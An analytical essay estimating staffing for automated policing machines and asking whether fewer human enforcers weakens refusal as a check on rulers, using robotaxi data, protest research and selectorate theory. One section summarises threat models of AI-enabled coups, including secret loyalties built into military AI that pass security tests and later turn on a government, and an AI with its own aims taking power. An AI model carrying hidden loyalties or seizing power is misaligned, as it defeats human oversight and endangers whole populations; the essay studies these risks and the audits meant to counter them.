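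There is some evidence that Waymo has at least one depot worker for every four vehicles. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that the company had over 3,800 vehicles in 14 cities, and depots with about 70 workers each. One depot per city would mean 980 workers, or 0.26 per vehicle. The San Francisco area alone has several depots, so the ratio is probably higher, unless only the larger depots have 70 workers. A worker there told an interviewer that the job was to park the cars in the right places, charge them, collect their data and deal with technical faults, while somebody else cleaned them.

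The 2021 military swarm exercise gives almost the same number. Eight or nine people on Northrop Grumman's team placed, recovered and maintained 174 vehicles. Staffing those jobs day and night would take 40 to 45 employees, or 0.23 to 0.26 per vehicle.

With 20 machines per desk and five employees to staff each desk, the state employs one operator for every four machines. Field staff therefore outnumber operators once there is more than one field worker for every four machines. At 43 machines per desk, the threshold is one field worker for every eight or nine machines.

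Operators also need supervisors. One supervisor for every ten operators is a guess based on ordinary offices, and at 20 machines per operator it would add 2,500 people. Northrop Grumman's team had one commander for its single operator, and that ratio would add 25,000 people.

The number of people needed to choose targets depends on how many decisions they make and how carefully, not on how many machines carry them out. Suppose a state detains 10,000 people a day. If an official spends 15 minutes on each case, the state needs about 515 officials. If each case gets ten hours of investigation, it needs over 20,000. A ruler who doesn't mind detaining the wrong people can manage with very few officials. Writing general rules, such as how many people make an illegal gathering, takes even fewer people.

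Somebody must also develop the software. Judging by its 2023 layoffs, Cruise had about 3,750 employees in all when it was running roughly 400 cars. A state might need several thousand engineers, or it might buy the work from a foreign supplier, but the number of engineers would not have to grow with each new machine. The table leaves out engineers and target selection.

| Machines per operator | Operators employed | Supervisors | Total with 0.1 field workers per machine | Total with 0.5 | Total with 1.5 |
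|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 560,000 | 600,000 | 700,000 |
| 3 | 167,000 | 16,700 | 193,000 | 233,000 | 333,000 |
| 20 | 25,000 | 2,500 | 37,500 | 77,500 | 177,500 |
| 43 | 11,600 | 1,200 | 22,800 | 62,800 | 162,800 |

If each operator handled 20 machines and each machine needed 0.5 field workers, raising the ratio to 43 machines per operator would cut the staff by 14,700 people. Halving the field staff would cut it by 25,000. A government that wanted a smaller payroll at that stage would do better to buy machines that seldom break and can charge themselves than to buy smarter software.

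### How this compares with today's police

In 2006, a United Nations analysis put the median at about 300 police officers per 100,000 inhabitants, and nearer 400 in western Asia and in eastern and southern Europe. The comparison is rough because, according to Our World in Data's *Police officers per 1,000 people* (2023), such data come from governments' own reports to the UN and the number of countries varies from year to year.

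Russia is heavily policed, with 893 sworn officers per 100,000 people (1.28 million for a 2017 population of 143.4 million), according to Small Arms Survey, a research organisation that studies weapons. It lists only 208 per 100,000 in China (2.89 million for 1,388 million people), but few people would say that China's government has little control. Counts of sworn officers can leave out paramilitary troops, auxiliaries and neighbourhood watchers, and they don't measure how the police use their power or how well they are armed. Small Arms Survey estimates that there are 1.9 police firearms per officer in Russia and 0.7 in China.

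A country of 50 million people would have 150,000 police at the world median rate and about 446,000 at Russia's rate. The 77,500 people needed for 100,000 machines would be about half the median police force and a sixth of the force at Russia's rate. If each operator ran three machines and the field staff stayed the same, the automated force would need 233,000 people, more than the median police force.

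But that comparison understates how many officers the machines could replace, because all 100,000 machines are on duty at once. If it takes five officers to fill a post around the clock, a force of 150,000 has at most 30,000 on duty at any moment. Replacing those 30,000 officers with 30,000 machines would take 23,250 people, or 15.5% of the original force, at 20 machines per operator and 0.5 field workers per machine. The table gives the share under the other assumptions.

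| Machines per operator | 0.1 field workers per machine | 0.5 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112% | 120% | 140% |
| 3 | 39% | 47% | 67% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 15.5% | 35.5% |
| 43 | 5% | 13% | 33% |

If each operator ran only one machine, the state would need more people than before, because it would replace five officers with five operators and then add mechanics. Many officers are detectives or office staff who work only by day, so fewer are on duty at night than this calculation assumes.

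### A machine is not an officer

The table assumes that one machine can do the work of one officer, which no machine on sale today can. In a single shift, an officer might break up a fight, question a witness, search a flat and talk a man down from a roof. A drone can't handcuff a suspect, but it can follow him down the street, cross a district in a couple of minutes and film everyone in a square.

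If a state needed three machines to replace each officer on duty, the 15.5% in the table would become 46.5%. At about six and a half machines per officer, the state would need as many people as before. Machines could therefore be much worse than officers at the job and still reduce the number of people needed.

Battery limits keep Sunflower Labs' security drones to at most eight hours of flight a day, so keeping one in the air around the clock takes at least three. Field staff have to look after all three, though only one is on duty at a time.

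The average number of machines per operator also depends heavily on the tasks that need the most operators. Suppose 80,000 of the 100,000 machines only watch, with one operator for every 43. Another 15,000 are patrol drones, with one pilot for every four, as American police are now allowed to fly them. The last 5,000 physically restrain people and need one operator each, as humanoids controlled through a headset do. The state then needs about 10,600 operators on duty, an average of just over nine machines each, and 53,000 on the payroll. The machines that restrain people make up 5% of the fleet but need 47% of the operators.

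A state could therefore run automated surveillance with few people long before it could automate arrests. It might send human officers to arrest the people its machines had found. For some years, that seems more likely than a force made up entirely of machines. The table's percentages don't apply to this arrangement, because the officers have to be added to the total.

### Borrowed police and hostile crowds

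Robotaxi staffing ratios come from machines that almost everybody wants to work, and they leave out helpers the company doesn't employ. Blasting News reports at least six emergencies in which police or firefighters had to move a stuck Waymo. In one, in August 2025, a car could not, even with remote help, get past traffic that had slowed for a fire near a motorway in Redwood City, California. The highway patrol drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call. Waymo has trained more than 30,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars, and has used gig workers to close doors that passengers left open. According to SFCTA, Waymo and San Francisco officials agree that the company relies too much on emergency workers to remove disabled cars.

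A state that had replaced its police with machines could not call on police officers to recover machines that got stuck. It would have to employ other people to do this, and they would need protection in a riot.

A crowd can stop robotaxis without meaning to. At San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only car park for the show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED. One motorist waited nearly two hours before crews removed the stuck cars. He told NBC that people got out and screamed at the Waymos "because there were no drivers", as EVwire reports. A hostile crowd could cover the cars' cameras, surround them, jam their radio links or set them on fire.

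Robotaxi companies can avoid large events. San Francisco now uses virtual fences to keep their cars out, according to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site summarising an investigation by the American magazine Fast Company. Machines that police a protest have to go into large gatherings like these.

Unrest would also make many machines need help at the same time. Suppose each of the 100,000 machines needs an operator 3.5% of the time on a quiet day. This keeps 3,500 of the 5,000 operators on duty busy, or 70%, about the level above which people tend to perform worse. Then protests break out in several cities, and a fifth of the machines need an operator 25% of the time. The 25% is invented because nobody has published such data for machines among hostile crowds.

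| | Quiet day | Unrest around a fifth of the machines | Unrest everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' worth of work | 3,500 | 7,800 | 25,000 |
| Operators needed on duty, each 70% busy | 5,000 | 11,100 | 35,700 |
| Machines per operator | 20 | 9 | 2.8 |
| Operators employed, at five per post | 25,000 | 55,700 | 178,600 |

Local protests would overwhelm the whole country's control rooms, even if every operator could help a machine in any city. Nationwide unrest would push the ratio of machines to operators below the three vehicles per operator that China once required. A state that boasted of 20 machines per operator in peacetime would have its lowest ratio when it most needed the machines.

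The state could get through a short emergency without hiring anyone. If all 25,000 operators worked 12 hours every day, 12,500 would be on duty at any time, enough for the local protests. The state would need 12,500 desks with reliable connections, and nobody could be ill or on leave. Tired operators would soon make more mistakes. For nationwide unrest, the same schedule would supply about a third of the operators needed.

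Overloaded control rooms also become hard to reach. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo. Even the mayor could not get through at first. The site also reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, which suggests the figure of over 1,500 given at the March hearing was the number of stops rather than cars.

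### Needing less help than a taxi

A ruler could also need fewer people than a taxi company would. Waymo's cars send requests for advice partly because a mistake could kill somebody and the company could lose its permit. A ruler who controls the courts and the press has less to fear from a mistake, and could let the machines decide most doubtful cases. If they decided four out of five cases that would otherwise lead to a request, the number of operators needed during nationwide unrest would fall from 178,600 to 35,700.

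Even a brutal ruler would accept only a limited amount of error, though surely more than Waymo would. Machines that can't distinguish demonstrators from bystanders will hurt the ruler's supporters too, and may bring more people onto the streets. They might also attack the state's own repair crews.

Some machines are also useful when they are stuck. A stranded robotaxi earns nothing and holds up traffic, but an armoured vehicle stopped across the entrance to a square still blocks it and can keep filming. The state can leave the vehicle there until an operator is free, as long as the crowd doesn't destroy it first.

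Much of the work can also be done later. Amazon's reviewers could check a busy lunch hour's purchases over an afternoon because receipts weren't urgent. Similarly, police can record a demonstration, identify people from the video and arrest them over the following weeks, without extra operators on the day. This works against protesters who go home afterwards, but not against a crowd about to enter the palace.

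These savings make it hard to say whether coercion would need more or fewer operators per machine than robotaxis do. A ruler who tolerates errors could probably run everyday surveillance with more machines per operator than Waymo does. But even three machines per operator looks optimistic today for controlling a determined crowd with machines that have to touch people.

### If AI replaces the remote assistants

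The strongest objection to all these headcounts is that software may soon provide the help that machines now get from people. The companies are working towards this. Motional told Markey in a letter that human-reviewed paths can become training data intended to reduce the need for assistance.

*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates parts of the assistant's job with a language model that monitors a fleet of cars from a data centre. Each car sends a list of lane markings, nearby objects and its intended path, which takes about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for the camera images. The model describes the scene, assesses the plan and scores from 0 to 10 how urgently a person should step in. An operator can then start with the most urgent car and read a short explanation, which should reduce the time lost switching between cars.

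In the researchers' own test, the system's "intervention failure rate" was 19.9% lower than that of a general model given the same information as text. This relative figure doesn't measure how many urgent cases the system would still miss on the road. The flawed plans in the data were also artificial, made by replacing what a human driver had done with a different manoeuvre, such as accelerating where the driver had kept a steady speed.

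A more basic weakness of FleetAgent as a substitute for a person is that it receives only what the car's software has recognised. If the car mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the message will list an obstacle, whereas a person looking at the video might see the shadow. FleetAgent also does not send the car guidance. The operator still does that through a separate system.

Sorting requests can still save labour. If it cut the average time per request by a third, an operator could look after about 30 machines instead of 20, and the state would need 16,700 operators instead of 25,000. With 0.5 field workers per machine, the total workforce would fall by 12%.

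*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that helps a person with daily activities. A model carries out the large reaching movements after a spoken command, then prompts the person to step in for difficult contact with objects, where such models tend to fail. This succeeded significantly more often than leaving the robot to itself, and was much less work for the person than steering it throughout. The people helping were the robot's users, not remote staff looking after a fleet. Still, the result suggests that automated arrests would often need human help, because they consist largely of difficult contact with somebody who may be fighting back.

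*Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a study in which 14 experienced teleoperators tested a touchscreen for remote assistants, describes an expert consensus that driverless cars will need remote human help for the foreseeable future. Researchers who design tools for remote operators may be inclined to think so, and an opinion from February 2025 is already old in this field.

The record of 2026 is better evidence, but it is mixed. Waymo says its cars' requests for remote help have fallen per mile. Yet as the company expands to 15 American cities, its cars keep meeting situations they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Missy Cummings estimates that a typical holdup takes about 20 minutes to resolve, and police officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo to make it call for support, GSMinfo reports.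 The software seems to be taking over routine questions first, while unusual ones still reach a person. People who resist a machine can deliberately create unusual situations, and will change their methods once the software can handle the old ones.

Waymo's expansion will test this in ordinary traffic. At its February ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 465 agents on duty. If the company ran them with the same 70 agents, each would cover about 286 cars, which would be strong evidence that software had replaced most of the agents.

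If software eventually replaced all of them, the 100,000 machines would still need 50,000 people at 0.5 field workers per machine, only about a third fewer than the original 77,500. At 0.1 field workers per machine, the total would fall from 37,500 to 10,000, plus engineers and whoever chose the targets. In the country of 50 million, those 10,000 field workers would amount to 20 per 100,000 inhabitants, a fifteenth of the median police force. The objection is therefore much stronger for small drones kept in docks than for vehicles that people have to wash, repair and tow.

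## Would needing fewer people free a ruler from depending on enforcers?

Needing fewer people would probably make enforcers' refusal to obey a weaker check on a ruler, but he would still depend on the people who remained. He could choose, pay and watch a small staff more easily than a large one. But each operator who stopped work could idle dozens of machines, and the damage would depend on how quickly somebody else could take over. The operators' knowledge of the machines' work might matter more than their number.

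The argument that automation threatens this check runs as follows:

1. Rulers need enforcers.
2. Enforcers sometimes refuse.
3. Machines reduce the number of people needed.
4. A smaller group is easier to select, pay and watch.
5. Refusal therefore becomes a weaker check.

### How much refusal has mattered

Barany (2011) assumes that all regimes depend on the loyalty of their soldiers and police. He argues that personal dictatorships depend on it most directly because they constantly use or threaten force.

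The best-known evidence that refusal can bring down a government comes from Stephan and Chenoweth (2008). *Why Civil Resistance Works* compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Among nonviolent campaigns, those that saw defections in the security forces were 46 times more likely to succeed. Stephan and Chenoweth counted only large-scale breakdowns in carrying out orders as defections, not individual desertions.

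The 46 multiplies the odds of success against failure, not the percentage chance of success. A campaign with odds of one to ten has about a 9% chance. Multiplying those odds by 46 raises the chance to about 82%, leaving partial successes aside. E-International Relations' review of the researchers' 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, gives a smaller figure, a 60% increase in the probability of success.

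Stephan and Chenoweth warn that their data don't record the order of events, so they can't establish causes. Soldiers may abandon a government because it is already losing. The sample also leaves out movements that governments crushed at the start, and the troops probably obeyed in many of those cases.

Security forces defected in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. In many of the European revolutions of 1989, civilians and bureaucrats changed sides while the security forces did not. A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines could still be deserted by civilians and bureaucrats. But officials may desert a ruler more readily when they doubt that his troops will fire, so the two kinds of desertion are hard to separate.

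Nepstad (2013), in *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, identified ten factors that help explain why some troops defect and others don't. She thought two were particularly influential: whether the troops benefit from the regime, and whether they expect it to survive. Even badly treated soldiers are unlikely to defect from a government they think will win. In a later presentation, *Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics* (2016), she arranged troops' responses on a scale that runs from loyalty through shirking, selective compliance and desertion to open disobedience and mutiny. Much of what weakens a government therefore falls short of openly refusing to fire on a crowd.

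### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

On that Monday evening about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, and the security forces let them pass. The day before, the country's leader, Erich Honecker, had ordered regional party chiefs to stop any further unrest before it began. The historian Hans-Hermann Hertle gives the fullest account of what happened next in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* (1999).

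Leipzig's police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, had about 8,000 police, secret police, soldiers and members of factory militias. He planned to prevent a march from forming. If that failed, his forces would split the march, surround each part and arrest the leaders. Another 5,000 party members and officials had instructions to win the crowd over by argument. The authorities had also tried to frighten people into staying home. Three days earlier the local newspaper had printed a commissioned letter in which a militia commander made clear that his men would use violence, according to *9 October in Leipzig*.

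Other people in the city were working to prevent bloodshed. The conductor Kurt Masur called three senior party officials to his home that afternoon, and together they prepared a statement promising dialogue and asking for calm. Leipzig radio broadcast it, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. Activists addressed 30,000 leaflets to both demonstrators and security forces, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*.

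In Berlin, interior ministry officials watched the city centre on a silent live video link and saw tens of thousands of people arrive within a quarter of an hour. The march set off between 6.15 and 6.30 p.m. At 6.35 Straßenburg got the interior minister's decision that the forces should protect themselves instead of attacking. The regional party command then ordered the forces to act only if demonstrators attacked. Its head, Helmut Hackenberg, had phoned Egon Krenz, the security chief in the party leadership, to ask whether to break up the march at the main station, but the march had passed the station by the time Krenz rang back.

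Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the withdrawal. *9 October in Leipzig* describes the forces withdrawing without orders from Berlin to intervene, while Runde Ecke Leipzig reports that the police chief suggested the retreat. Krenz's supporters later credited his personal intervention. If Hertle's sequence of events is right, Krenz's call came too late to decide anything that evening.

Some enforcers did refuse. Only one militia battalion appeared at full strength. Five militia companies had only 40% to 58% of their members present, because the rest had stayed at home or changed sides. A company had roughly 100 members, so the five were missing about 250 people in a force of 8,000. Even with a full turnout, marchers would have outnumbered the security forces by more than eight to one. Hertle concludes that the unexpected size of the crowd broke the forces' will to act.

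Leipzig is therefore a weaker example of refusal than its reputation suggests. Machines could have replaced the militiamen who didn't turn up, but that would hardly have changed the balance. A few commanders made the more important decision when they judged that police methods could not clear the streets and did not try anything worse. If Honecker could have sent orders straight to armed machines, he would not have needed Straßenburg's or Hackenberg's agreement. That danger comes from removing the commanders in between, and would exist whether each operator looked after three machines or 40.

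### Coups with hardly any people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, make the strongest case that a ruler could stop depending on enforcers. They point out that even dictators have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy going. AI that is more capable than people in every area could do all this work, so a very small group, or one person, could seize power even in an established democracy.

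They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state or military leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey him alone. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into military robots, which would pass their security tests and later turn on the government. Or a few insiders could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until the group was strong enough to take over. The military would not have to be fully automated, because a few battalions have been enough for some past coups.

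Each of these plans still needs people at the beginning to buy the systems, approve them, install them and hand over command. If someone plants a secret loyalty in a system, their colleagues must fail to notice it or agree to keep quiet. The chance to refuse therefore passes to engineers, auditors and procurement officials, and it comes earlier, while the machines are being ordered or inspected. This is why Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing systems for secret loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. An engineer at that stage may find it harder than a soldier facing a crowd to know what refusing would prevent.

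The systems described in the report are also well beyond the robotaxis and humanoids of 2026, which still need people to advise, charge and recover them. The report is better evidence about what a ruler could do if machines needed no human support than about how soon machines will reach that point.

A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that someone who takes power through AI has to trust it, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. That would make it easy for an AI with its own aims to take power for itself. A ruler who dismissed his generals would then depend on software he might understand less well than he understood them.

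### Choosing, paying and watching a smaller staff

A ruler could more easily fill a smaller staff from a favoured group. In Syria, 74% of the population were Sunni and 11% Alawite, but Alawites held over 90% of senior security posts and officers' commissions, according to Nepstad. The Alawite-dominated government could fill its officer corps from its own community but not its whole army, and the army split during the uprising. In a hypothetical country of 50 million people, a favoured minority of 11% would have to supply one in 37 of its members to fill a police force of 150,000. If machines cut the number needed to the 23,250 estimated earlier, one in 237 would be enough. The ruler could then staff every control room and depot with members of that minority, who would have a great deal to lose if he fell.

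Pay is more complicated. Selectorate theory uses two quantities to describe how leaders keep supporters. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate, S, as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition, W, as the smallest number of those people whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

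In their example, a leader has $1,000, enough to buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can instead give each of them $100, which they will prefer. If she needs 100, she can give each only $10, and they will prefer the public good. So a leader who depends on few people has reason to bribe them and neglect everyone else.

A small coalition is not enough to make the bribes cheap, because a rival can offer the same few people the same money. What keeps supporters loyal is the fear that the rival will drop them once he has won. He will need only W people out of S, so a defector's chance of a place in the new coalition is W/S. In a simplified version of the model, with cash payments only and a rival who offers his supporters the whole budget in his first year, the leader has to spend this share of her budget to match him:

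share = (1 − δ) / (1 − δ × W/S)

Here δ is the value that supporters place on next year's payment relative to this year's. If δ is 0.9, the leader must spend about 10% of the budget when she needs one in 100 of the eligible people, 18% when she needs half, and 53% when she needs nine in ten. For a given δ, this share depends only on the ratio of W to S. Needing ten people out of 20 therefore costs as much in total as needing 100 out of 200, though each of the ten receives ten times as much.

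An ordinary operator has no say in choosing the leader, so the theory doesn't apply to him directly. But *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (2001), by the same researchers, describes a leader losing power when supporters defect and she can't quickly replace them. Operators could bring down a ruler in much the same way if nobody else could do their jobs. In their case, S is roughly the number of people trained to do the work. A ruler with 350 posts and only 350 trained operators would have to pay heavily for their loyalty. If he trained 3,500, each operator would know that there were nine others who could replace him.

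A ruler who needs few people but wants them cheap and obedient has to train many more than he needs, and every one of them learns how the machines work and how to disrupt them. This undoes part of the gain from automation. A small staff can also conspire more easily. In AD 193, Rome's Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Pertinax, whom they were well paid to protect, and auctioned his throne.

The theory also gives each supporter equal weight, which is unrealistic here. An operator can misdirect a few dozen machines a shift, but an engineer who can send an update to the whole fleet could stop every machine at once.

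Watching the staff would become much easier. The militiamen in Leipzig were able to stay at home, and some loyal officers may not have known who was missing until the evening. A control room's computers record each operator's answers and how long they took. The ruler could also send one request in 20 to two operators and compare their answers, which would add only 5% to the workload. Moving the work to a screen makes this supervision possible, whatever the size of the staff.

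### If half the operators stop work

In the hypothetical fleet of 3,000 machines, 70 operators are on duty and each machine needs one minute of help an hour. If half the operators stop work, the other 35 can give 2,100 minutes of help an hour, which keeps 2,100 machines running and leaves 900 stopped.

| Operators who stop work | Operators left | Machines running |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | about 2,950 |
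| 20 | 50 | up to 2,950 |
| 35 | 35 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,200 |
| 70 | 0 | 0, once each has asked for help |

The first 20 operators to strike would do little more than lengthen waits, because they were the spare capacity. After that, each additional striker would stop about 60 machines. An operator's refusal can therefore have a much larger effect than a police officer's, which takes only one officer off the street. But a handful of isolated objectors would achieve little, so operators would have to organise to have any real leverage.

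Operators could do the same damage with less risk by slowing down. If all 70 took two minutes over each answer instead of one, they could keep only 2,100 machines running. This would be shirking on Nepstad's scale, and an operator could defend it by claiming to be careful. The ruler's records would show slower answers but might not show why.

If half the operators walked out, the number of stopped machines would grow by about 15 a minute at first, then more slowly, reaching nearly 600 after an hour. That might be decisive in a palace coup, but in a long dispute an hour gives managers time to phone off-duty operators.

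The ruler's best defence against a strike is the employees who keep working. Seventy desks staffed around the clock need about 350 employees. If half went on strike, the other 175 could still cover every desk by working 67 hours a week each. They would be exhausted within weeks, and some might join the strike, but the ruler would have those weeks to find replacements.

How hard it would be to replace remote operators depends on the job. Somebody who only confirms whether a road is clear might learn the work in days, while the Air Force's course for drone crews took 83 days. Supervisors and soldiers could do some of the jobs immediately. In August 1981, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers two days after they walked out. The strike failed even though the controllers were highly skilled and hard to replace. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues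 who had stayed at work kept a large share of flights going, though rebuilding the workforce took years.

A ruler might not need all his machines, either. With 2,100 of 3,000 running, he could withdraw them from quiet districts and keep the capital covered. The strikers would have the most leverage during unrest, when requests had already used up the spare capacity. If requests tripled, the 35 operators still at work could keep only 700 machines running.

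### Does distance make harm easier?

An operator in a distant room doesn't face the crowd, which might make it easier to carry out a brutal order. Research on drone crews only partly supports this worry. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle et al., 2014) surveyed 1,084 operators and found that 4.3% reported symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10–18% among troops returning from deployment.

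*Mental health diagnoses and counseling among pilots of remotely piloted aircraft in the United States Air Force* (Otto and Webber, 2013) compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for factors such as age and previous deployments, it found no significant difference in the rate of mental health problems.

So remote killing does distress some people, perhaps because a drone crew may watch a person for days before a strike and then see the result. But most of these crews kept flying despite the distress, and their symptoms may also have come from shift work and long hours. The studies didn't measure how many operators refused an order, which would matter most here.

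The psychologist Stanley Milgram measured obedience in experiments he described in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). He told participants to give another person what seemed to be increasingly severe electric shocks. About 65% continued to the highest shock when the victim was in another room, compared with 30% when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate. When the experimenter left and gave his orders by telephone, only about 21% continued to the end. Critics doubt that all the participants believed the shocks were real. If the pattern holds for operators, a ruler would want them far from the victims but close to their supervisors, and a guarded control room provides both.

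### What an operator knows

People can't refuse to take part in something they don't know about. A robotaxi assistant may see a street for a few seconds, answer one question and move on to a car in another city. The agent who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin wasn't choosing to pass it in the way a driver would. A state could divide its work the same way. One operator might confirm that a gate is open and another that a man is wearing a red jacket, and neither would need to know that a machine was about to arrest him.

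Something close to this has already happened with military software. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and the company decided not to renew its contract. The Intercept reported in 2019 that online gig workers had labelled images for the same project, apparently without knowing what it was for. They therefore couldn't object the way the employees did after finding out, though we can't assume that they would have.

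It's harder to keep operators ignorant when a machine is in serious trouble. If a crowd has surrounded it, the person who helps has to see the crowd. A state could hide more by sending a written summary instead of video, much as FleetAgent does for cars, but the operator would then miss whatever the software had failed to recognise. Keeping operators ignorant therefore makes them less competent, especially in the confrontations where the ruler most needs obedience. Operators also talk to each other and read the news, so they may work out what a series of harmless questions is being used for.

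### Operators with no tie to the crowd

Nepstad argues that soldiers have strong moral reasons not to repress their own people, and that these may outweigh their fear of punishment. A ruler can avoid this problem by using outsiders. During Bahrain's uprising in 2011, Saudi Arabia sent 1,000 troops and the United Arab Emirates sent 500 police, and Bahrain's own forces stayed loyal. Nepstad suggests that foreign reinforcements also make local troops think the government will survive.

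Remote work makes outsiders cheaper and easier to hire. Waymo's agents in the Philippines advise cars on American streets, and workers in Manila earn a few hundred dollars a month helping robots in Japanese shops recover from errors. None of these workers has to move abroad or live among the people their work affects. These cases show that companies can hire remote operators overseas, but the work involves traffic and soft drinks, so they don't show that such operators would help hurt strangers.

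A ruler also has less power over offshore operators than over his own subjects, because he can't easily imprison them or threaten their families. Nepstad lists three methods for keeping troops loyal: punishment, money, and ethnic or sectarian favouritism. With offshore operators, he would be left mainly with money. If he hired abroad because his own people might refuse orders on grounds of conscience, he would give a foreign government power over his police, since the country where the operators worked could close the control room or cut its connection.

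### Which premises depend on the ratio

The number of machines per operator directly affects only the claim that machines reduce the number of people needed. Even for that claim, field workers matter more once one operator can look after 20 machines. The evidence that rulers have needed enforcers, and that enforcers have refused orders, comes from a world without such machines, so it doesn't depend on any ratio.

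How easily a ruler can select, pay and watch operators depends only partly on how many machines each one runs. Selection does become easier as the total staff shrinks, but loyalty depends more on how many trained people are waiting to take over, and surveillance on whether the work passes through a computer. A ruler with three machines per operator and thousands of eager replacements could be safer than one with 43 machines per operator and a few irreplaceable specialists.

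Refusal therefore probably becomes a weaker check, though not necessarily. A higher ratio of machines to operators leaves fewer people who could refuse, but each of them can stop more machines. The ruler gains if he can replace operators quickly; otherwise he may be more vulnerable. Resistance may also depend on what operators see, which the ratio doesn't measure. A thousand operators who answer yes-or-no questions about scenes they never see in full might resist less than 50 pilots who watch the same square all day.
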